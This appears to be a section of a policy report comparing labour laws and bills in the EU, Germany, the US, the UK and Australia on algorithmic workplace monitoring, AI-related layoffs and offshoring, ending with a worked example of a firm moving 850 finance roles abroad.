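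The right has limits. In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court decided that a company could let staff use ChatGPT in a browser with their own accounts without the works council's consent, because the employer had no access to the usage data. Most small firms have no works council, although employees can elect one in any workplace with at least five permanent staff. Councils can also lack the knowledge to assess software, as did the one that tried to figure out the German courier app. Since 2021 a council that has to assess AI can call in an expert at the employer's expense.

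An OECD experiment in three German firms offers some evidence that employers can involve workers without losing productivity. According to Aloisi and De Stefano, consultation preserved the productivity gains and improved job quality. But three firms is a very small sample, and companies that agree to such an experiment may have better relations with their staff than most. The experiment also concerned consultation, in which an employer can listen to workers and then ignore them. It is weaker evidence about a right to withhold consent, which could lead to better systems or just longer negotiations.

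Aloisi and De Stefano argue that consultation shortly before a system is installed gives workers no real influence, because by then the employer has signed the contract and the supplier has configured the software. They want collective bargaining to cover the system's design as well. Involving workers early can change a decision even when they have no legal right to be involved, if the employer wants to listen, as when the British supermarket dropped a robotic picking arm after workers tried it.

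### Rules outside the EU

Since January 2022, a California law known as AB 701 has required large warehouse employers to give each worker a written description of every quota and of what happens to those who miss it. A quota may not prevent workers from taking their breaks or using the toilet. Workers who think it does can ask for 90 days of their own speed data. The law covers employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state. New York, Washington, Minnesota and Oregon have since passed similar laws.

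In 2024 California's labour commissioner fined Amazon 5.9 million dollars, or 100 dollars for each of 59,017 violations at two warehouses. Amazon appealed, saying it had no fixed quotas because it compares workers with their colleagues. The commissioner replied that the law was meant to prevent this kind of system. Workers who have to keep up with an unknown average can't tell when it is safe to slow down. If Amazon's argument succeeded, employers could avoid the law by ranking workers instead of setting fixed quotas.

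AB 701 doesn't cap the speed of work, so an employer can demand 300 items an hour as long as it discloses the quota and leaves time for breaks. California's legislature also passed a broader bill, the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have restricted the use of automated systems to discipline and dismiss workers in any industry. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, partly because it would have required employers to give notice of even harmless tools.

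The UK government is still deciding on rules for monitoring technology at work. Its consultation, *Make Work Pay* (2026), sought the views of employers and workers between July and September 2026 but does not itself change the law. A 2025 act had already loosened the British version of Article 22, so companies can now leave most of their significant decisions to a machine if they offer safeguards such as a human review afterwards.

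The ILO has worked on standards for platform work that resemble the EU directive. At its annual conference in June 2025, governments, employers and unions opted for a binding convention and a non-binding recommendation, and scheduled the final vote for June 2026. The 2025 text would require platforms to tell workers how they use automated systems and, if a worker asks, to have a person review decisions such as suspending an account. An ILO convention binds only the countries that ratify it, so a conference vote alone doesn't give a driver in Manila or Lagos new rights.

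### Where the job is located

Most of these rules apply only in the country or state that made them. A German works council has no say over monitoring in a service centre in Kraków, and California's quota law doesn't apply in Nevada. The GDPR reaches further because it covers data that a company's European offices process, even if the people concerned live elsewhere. A retailer that scores its agents in Manila from an office in Paris therefore probably has to comply with it. If the retailer instead hires a Philippine contractor that decides for itself how to monitor its staff, the GDPR generally doesn't apply to that monitoring, although Philippine data protection law does. Outsourcing jobs can therefore remove more of the workers' protection under European rules than moving the jobs within the company.

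None of the rules requires an employer to justify where it puts a job. Article 22 and the Parliament's proposal cover decisions that software makes or supports, and it is normally people who decide to close an office. Workers who lose their jobs may have rights under separate redundancy laws, but these apply whether or not the employer uses software.

The Parliament's proposal comes closest to addressing the location of work in its provisions on task allocation. If a company changed its call-routing program to send half of the calls from Lyon to Manila, workers' representatives could argue that the company had to consult them because the update directly affected the allocation of tasks. In Germany, a works council can already use its say over the phone system to bargain in such a case. Neither the representatives nor the works council could stop the move. The retailer in the first section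 could explain every shift to its payroll clerks, have a manager review every warning and still send 60 of their jobs to Poland.

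## Rules on moving the jobs themselves

In most rich countries an employer can move office jobs abroad without anyone's permission. The law usually requires only notice, information and consultation, and in some places severance pay. Workers' influence over the move depends largely on when these duties start.

### Collective redundancies in the EU

If the retailer's 100 payroll clerks all worked in Lyon, the EU's directive on collective redundancies would cover both the 60 whose jobs move to Poland and the 40 replaced by software. The directive applies to dismissals for any reason unrelated to the individual worker, so a firm can't avoid it by citing AI rather than wages as the reason.

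Some countries apply the rules when a workplace of any size makes 20 dismissals within 90 days. Others count dismissals over 30 days, with a threshold of 10 in a workplace with 21 to 99 employees, 10% of the staff in one with 100 to 299, and 30 in a larger one. A company that closed a nine-person accounts team in each of 20 offices would cut 180 jobs and stay below all these thresholds. National laws can be stricter, but job cuts from centralisation may fall outside the rules in this way, much as they are missing from Eurofound's statistics.

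The duty to consult starts when the employer is contemplating redundancies. In 2009 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about a Fujitsu Siemens factory in Finland, that consultation must begin once a strategic decision compels the employer to plan for redundancies. A subsidiary must consult even if its parent company made the decision. The employer must tell workers' representatives in writing why it plans the cuts, how many people and which jobs they affect, when they will happen and how it will choose whom to dismiss. The list doesn't include where the work will go or how much the firm will save, although representatives can ask for other relevant information.

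The two sides must then discuss ways to avoid the redundancies or soften their effects. They must aim for an agreement but don't have to reach one. The employer also notifies a public authority, and the dismissals normally can't take effect for another 30 days.

Few authorities can block job cuts permanently. Greece's labour ministry used to have this power, and refused to let the cement maker AGET Iraklis carry out collective redundancies. In 2016 the Court of Justice found that EU law doesn't rule out a veto in principle, but that the Greek criteria were too vague and restricted the freedom to do business. In France, a large employer needs the labour administration's approval for its redundancy plan. The administration checks the procedure and the support for workers, but not whether the cuts are necessary. A German works council can't stop a closure, but it can use a conciliation board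 to force the employer to agree to a social plan with severance pay. The same kind of board settles disputes over monitoring software.

### European Works Councils

A works council in one country has little access to managers who make their plans at a headquarters in another. Employees can therefore ask for a European Works Council in any company with at least 1,000 employees in the EU, including at least 150 in each of two countries. About 1,000 companies have one, roughly a quarter of those eligible.

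Management must inform and consult the council about transnational matters, such as closures and transfers of work that affect several countries. Consultation should start early enough for the council's opinion to influence the decision. But companies have often disputed what counts as transnational or informed the council after the decision was final. In 1997 French courts ordered Renault to suspend the closure of its factory in Vilvoorde, Belgium, because the company hadn't consulted its council. Renault then consulted the council and closed the factory that summer.

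The EU adopted a reform in late 2025. Countries have until January 2028 to write it into national law, and it applies from January 2029. Management will have to give a reasoned written reply to the council's opinion before deciding. The reform also clarifies which matters are transnational, limits what a company can keep confidential and requires countries to set financial penalties strong enough to deter violations. The European Parliament had asked for an explicit right to have courts suspend decisions that companies make without proper consultation. The final text doesn't include that right, although national law may allow such suspensions.

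Under the clearer definition, a plan is transnational if management can reasonably expect it to affect workers in at least two EU countries. Moving payroll from Lyon to the company's own office in Kraków would qualify, because it changes the work at both sites. Moving it from Lyon to Manila might not, unless another European office also lost or gained work. A company could therefore have to consult more widely about moving jobs within the EU than about moving them out of it.

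### Consultation and redeployment in Australia

In Australia, consultation usually starts later. Awards, which set minimum conditions for an industry or occupation, typically require an employer to consult about major changes once it has made a "definite decision". The employer must then describe the changes and their likely effects in writing and genuinely consider what employees say, but it can withhold commercially sensitive information. An employer that decides to dismiss 15 or more people for economic, technological or structural reasons must also notify a government agency and the relevant unions.

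The Qantas case shows why this timing matters. In August 2026 the airline could still say it had decided nothing. When it announced the deal in November, it promised to consult employees and unions before deciding what would happen to each person, Xinhua reported. Those talks can affect who moves to another role, but by then it is late to change whether the work leaves. According to Australian Aviation's *‘Keep your word’* (2026), the Australian Services Union demanded "an honest explanation" of what had changed since August. Under EU rules, a union could have argued that the duty to consult began while the company was still negotiating.

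New technology can also trigger the duty to consult. The law firm Pinsent Masons expects the duty to apply when data centres introduce automated monitoring or AI-assisted security. But only 33.2% of the members whom the Australian Services Union surveyed in 2026 reported consultation specifically about AI (McNamara, 2026, *Worker union criticises ‘uncoordinated, employer and developer-centric’ AI rollout*). The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, since many AI tools don't change a job enough to count as a major change.

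Australian law also gives employers a reason to look for other roles. If it would have been reasonable to redeploy someone within the company or an associated one, the dismissal isn't a "genuine redundancy", and the person may be able to claim unfair dismissal. In 2025 the High Court ruled in a dispute at a coal mine that the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, can consider whether the employer could have given employees the work its contractors were doing. This might help a Sydney accountant whose employer uses contractors for similar work, but it is less clear that it would help someone whose own job has gone to a contractor in Bengaluru. The usual remedy for unfair dismissal is compensation or the person's old job back, and the outsourcing continues.

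A court can find an outsourcing decision unlawful if the employer made it for a prohibited reason, as Qantas did when it outsourced its ground handling at ten airports in 2020. One prohibited reason is to prevent workers from exercising a workplace right, such as the right to take industrial action. The employer has to prove that this wasn't a substantial reason for its decision, and the Federal Court of Australia found that Qantas hadn't. The High Court of Australia unanimously dismissed the airline's appeal in *Qantas Airways Limited & Anor v Transport Workers Union of Australia* (2023).

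Qantas had to pay A$120 million in compensation and A$90 million in penalties, together about two years of the savings it had expected from outsourcing. But the workers didn't get their jobs back. The case offers little help to the head-office staff, because saving on wages is a lawful reason to outsource.

### American bills against offshoring

US federal law requires employers with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' notice of a large layoff or closure. They don't have to consult anyone or say where the work is going. Several bills would go further. The three most relevant to offshoring and AI-related cuts date from 2025 and will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

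The Keep Call Centers in America Act, from the Democrat Ruben Gallego and the Republican Jim Justice, would require large call-centre employers to notify the Department of Labor 120 days before moving work abroad. The department would publish a list of companies that move work abroad, and those companies would generally lose access to new federal grants and loans for up to five years. Agents would have to tell callers where they are located, and companies would have to disclose the use of AI. Callers could ask for a person in the United States. Since 2012, Italy has had similar rules on notice and call transfers for call centres that move outside the EU.

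The right to a transfer could reduce the savings considerably. In the earlier pooling example, moving a team with a workload of 50 abroad saved 1,160 an hour. If a fifth of callers immediately ask for someone at home, the firm needs 47 people abroad and 14 at home, and the saving falls to 850. If half ask, it falls to 540. By contrast, the proposed fine of up to 10,000 dollars a day for failing to give notice might not deter a large company, and losing federal money would matter only to companies that receive it.

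Senator Bernie Moreno's HIRE Act (Halting International Relocation of Employment) would cover far more kinds of work. It would put a 25% tax on payments to foreign companies or individuals for services that benefit American consumers, and would stop firms from deducting those payments from their taxable profit. The revenue would fund apprenticeships and retraining. The authorities wouldn't have to establish why a job moved, because the tax depends only on the payment.

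In the first section's cost example, home labour cost 30 an hour, foreign labour 15 including the cost of distance, and software 20. At the 21% federal corporate tax rate, if a firm can deduct neither the payment nor the new tax, foreign labour would cost it as much as home labour priced at 23.70 an hour. That is still less than the 30 for home labour but more than the 20 for software, so the firm would buy the software instead of bringing the job home. The tax could therefore reduce offshoring without saving the American job.

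It would also raise costs for firms that keep using foreign labour, and they would probably pass some of this on to customers. India, which exports a large share of its IT services to the United States, could respond with its own taxes. When India taxed foreign digital companies, the United States threatened tariffs in 2021, so retaliation over services is a realistic risk. The United States also exports more services than it imports. Workers in the receiving countries have the most to lose. In the earlier example, a recruit abroad earned 6,400 a year more than in the next best job, and would lose that gain whether the work returned to the United States or went to software.

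Some newer bills focus on helping people who lose their jobs. Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) proposes a federal trust fund for workers and jobseekers, with contributions from the companies that benefit most from AI. Bramwell's *Sen. Ron Wyden Pushes Bills to Tax Data Centers, Aid Displaced Workers* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Senator Wyden proposed a tax on data centres and aid for displaced workers. If such a tax raised the price of software while leaving foreign labour untaxed, it would make offshoring slightly more attractive, the opposite of the HIRE Act's effect.

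### Reporting layoffs caused by AI

The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, a bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Mark Warner, would require large companies and federal agencies to report every quarter how many people they had laid off substantially because of AI. They would also report how many they had hired or retrained because of it, and how many vacancies they had left unfilled. The Department of Labor would publish the results.

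The main difficulty is that the employer decides what counts as the cause of a layoff. New York State's layoff notice form has included a checkbox for automation since March 2025. By early 2026, none of the roughly 160 companies that had filed notices, including Amazon, had ticked it. AI may have played no part in any of those layoffs, but some employers probably preferred to give another reason.

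Officials can investigate causes if the law gives them the power and a specific question to answer. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme that stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022, the Department of Labor examined whether a move abroad had contributed importantly to job losses, and it could demand company records. It is easier to establish whether a team in India now does the work than how much of a reorganisation was due to AI. Another approach is to make the employer prove its reasons, as in the Qantas ground-handling case, but that dispute took three years to reach a final ruling on liability.

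### What Australian unions propose

The Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU), the national federation, made its main proposal more than a year before the Qantas announcement. Its *Unions seek enforceable agreements on the use of AI* calls for a law requiring employers to reach an "AI Implementation Agreement" with their workforce before introducing AI. The agreements would include guarantees on job security, retraining, privacy and transparency, and a national AI authority would support them. The ACTU's assistant secretary, Joseph Mitchell, also said employers who didn't comply should lose government funding, HR Leader reported.

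This would go well beyond consultation. The employers' association Ai Group objects that the law shouldn't unreasonably prevent employers from deciding how and when to adopt AI, according to HRD's *Ai Group critical of union push for AI agreements*. Its concern is reasonable if one side can delay every software update indefinitely. Quick access to arbitration would reduce that risk, as conciliation boards do in Germany.

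On 6 November, Sugue (2026) reported in *Unions urge AI workplace protections in Senate inquiry* that ACTU secretary Melissa Donnelly had told a parliamentary committee that existing workplace rules don't adequately protect people from job losses or surveillance. Four days later, on the day of the Qantas announcement, the prime minister promised legislation with mandatory AI protections and a regulator to enforce them. ACTU's *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation* cites the Qantas cuts as a reason to act. During the 2025 election campaign, the Greens had proposed a narrower measure, a division for AI and workplace change at the national workplace tribunal. The Parliamentary Budget Office lists July 2026 as the proposal's starting date.

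Rules on AI may not suit the problem that unions now describe. Duneja (2026) reports in *The AI layoff question* that Donnelly fears companies use AI "simply as a cover" for cutting Australian jobs. If that is right, much of the harm comes from ordinary offshoring, and a law that applies only when an employer introduces AI would not cover it. Duneja also reports the Reserve Bank of Australia's view that AI hasn't yet caused widespread job losses, although job adverts are weakening in the more exposed occupations. Donnelly's other demand, for transparency and genuine consultation about decisions that affect jobs, would help workers whatever the cause. To make a difference in a case like Qantas, the duty to consult would have to begin before the employer makes a definite decision.

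### Moving 850 office roles

Suppose a firm moves 850 finance and human resources roles to a contractor in India and plans to automate half of the work three years later. At the invented costs from the Qantas example (150,000 a year per role at home and 60,000 at the contractor, in whichever currency applies), the move saves 76.5 million a year. The table shows what each rule would require if the firm were located where that rule applies.

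| Rule | Status | What the firm discloses | What it pays or changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU collective redundancies | In force | Reasons, numbers, timing, selection criteria | Consults before dismissing anyone; waits 30 days after notifying the authority |
| European Works Council reform | Applies from 2029 | The plan and its effects, if it affects at least two EU countries | Replies in writing before deciding |
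| Australian workplace law | In force | The change and its likely effects, once decided | Consults, considers redeployment, pays up to 16 weeks' redundancy pay |
| US layoff notice | In force | Dates and jobs | Gives 60 days' notice or owes up to 60 days' pay |
| Keep Call Centers in America Act | Bill | Nothing, because these aren't call-centre jobs | Nothing |
| HIRE Act | Bill | Payments to the contractor | About 23 million a year if the tax covers all the work |
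| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Bill | Probably no AI layoffs | Nothing |
| ACTU agreements | Proposal | How it uses AI, if it introduces any | Job guarantees, if an agreement covers these roles |

None of the rules would prevent the move, but some would make it slower or more expensive. Each month of delay costs the firm 6.4 million in lost savings, or 7,500 per role. Workers' representatives can use this in negotiations, because the firm may offer better severance pay to avoid another month of consultation. In Australia, 16 weeks' pay at 2,000 a week would come to 27.2 million for all 850 people, or less if some were redeployed. The firm would recover the full amount from its savings in a little over four months.

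The HIRE Act would take more, cutting the annual saving an American firm keeps after corporate tax from about 60 million to 37 million. The move would still save money, and the firm could also dispute how much payroll work benefits American consumers.

Three years later, the contractor automates half the work and cuts 425 jobs in India. The firm's own employees had already lost those jobs, so the firm has no new redundancy duty in Europe or Australia and doesn't have to give an American layoff notice. The layoff-reporting bill probably wouldn't cover the cuts either, because the workers are employed by a foreign contractor. Under the HIRE Act, the firm would pay less tax if the contractor passed on the savings from automation.

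If the firm had automated half the work at home first and then moved the rest, it would have had to report 425 AI layoffs under the American bill and reach an agreement on AI under the ACTU's proposal. Both routes eliminate the same 850 jobs at home. Rules that apply only to AI-related cuts by the original employer therefore give firms a reason to move the work before they automate it. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring large employers to report who does the work after a move, including at their contractors, and to update the figures for several years.
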